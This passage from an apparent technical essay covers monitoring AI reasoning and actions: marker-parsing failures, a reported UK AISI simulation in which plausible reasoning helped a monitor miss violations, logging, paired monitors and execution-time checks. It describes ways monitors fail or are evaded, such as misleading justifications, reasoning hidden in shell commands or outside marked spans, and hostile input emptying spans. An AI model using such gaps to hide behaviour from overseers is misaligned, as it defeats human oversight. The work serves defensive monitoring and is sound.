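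The fifth indicator can even be negative. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports a simulation by UK AISI in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19 percent when it saw only the actions and 51 percent when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI's documentation doesn't give the number of records or explain the difference. A plausible explanation in the reasoning may have made the actions look acceptable. UK AISI warns that models from the same family may share blind spots, but shared blind spots alone wouldn't explain why the monitor did worse with more information.

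The framework has no separate indicator for whether the monitor receives the right part of the output. Davies and Bearman suggest looking for the earliest broken condition when several indicators worsen together. By that rule, a parser that loses the reasoning could be mistaken for a model that has stopped writing it. Publishing the stray rate, measured on bad replies where possible, alongside the other indicators would help distinguish the two cases.

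### Making a monitor less dependent on markers

The most useful step is to store the token ids of the prompt and the output, along with the position where generation began. A developer can use these to reconstruct any later field and correct a parser's mistakes. The same log should also record the stop reason, the versions of the model, template and parser, and any intervention by the server, such as an injected end-of-thinking token.

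The monitor should then read the whole output, including tool names and arguments. Models have written reasoning inside shell commands, and a normal answer occasionally contains the only mention, as in Young's 48 answer-only replies. If the monitor is a language model, its software should encode the output so that quoted markers can't become message boundaries.

UK AISI's result complicates this advice, because putting everything into one prompt made that monitor worse. Running two separate checks avoids the problem. One check gets only the actions, the other gets the full output, and either can raise an alarm. The pair can't miss more violations than the action check alone, which in UK AISI's simulation means it would miss at most 19 percent. It would raise more false alarms, though, since each check adds its own. Google also uses separate monitors for reasoning and actions, according to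 thezvi.

A monitor should log each missing or repeated marker as an event, even if the parser produces a clean result. Most will have harmless causes, but each one indicates which text to read next.

| Event | Possible causes | What to read |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking is on, but the span is empty | Habit from training, prefill, parser fault | The whole reply |
| The span never closes | Length limit, repetition loop | The stop reason and the last part of the text |
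| A second end-of-thinking token appears | Reasoning continued after a forced ending, or a quoted tag | The text between the two tokens |
| The model closes a span in thinking-off mode | Further training has brought reasoning back | The text before the token |
| A tool-call marker appears, but the record has no call | Mismatched formats, request cut off | The raw request and the tool's own log |

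Hostile input can also leave a reasoning span empty, so an empty span is never evidence that a model had nothing to hide.

Actions need a check at the point where they execute. The program that sends the email or deletes the file has the final arguments, whatever format the model used and whatever the parser recorded. It can block a forbidden action regardless of why the model requested it. This matters most when there is little other evidence. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue. An execution check misses bad advice to a user, which involves no action. It also comes late, after the model may have spent hours preparing a harmful step from harmless-looking ones.

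Reading the reasoning can help there if the monitor is running. Davies and Bearman discuss a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face. OpenAI has said its reasoning monitor would probably have caught the activity, but the monitor wasn't running at the time.

Each combination of model, template and parser needs its own test, run with thinking on and off. Three models, two templates and three parsers make 18 combinations, or 36 tests, though developers may not plan to use many of them. A short test can include a direct answer, a reply with reasoning, two tool calls in a row, a quoted marker and a reply that hits the length limit. For each, the developer compares the parsed fields with the token ids. A second test can place a sentence the monitor should flag in the reasoning, the reply and a tool argument. If the monitor flags it in only one place, the problem is more likely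 to be in the text the monitor receives than in how it classifies that text.

### Markers as a first filter

Despite these failures, special tokens are worth checking because the check takes almost no compute. Counting the boundary tokens in a reply only requires comparing integers, while having a second model read the full reply can take as much compute as writing it did. Google's safeguards for Argon combine simple text-matching rules with classifiers, probes and reasoning monitors.

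In the earlier example, where 40 percent of bad replies strayed, 139 of the 10,000 replies had reasoning outside the span, and 40 of those were bad. Suppose all 139 also contained an unusual marker pattern. Sending only these to a monitor that reads everything and catches 90 percent of the bad ones would add 36 catches, raising the total from 54 to 90. This monitor would read 1.4 percent of the replies in full.

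If only half of the straying bad replies had an unusual pattern, the total would be 72. The filter helps least with thinking off, because an empty span is then normal and leaked reasoning usually adds no extra token, as in Zhu and colleagues' trained Qwen3-8B. In that mode, a monitor has to read the reply itself.
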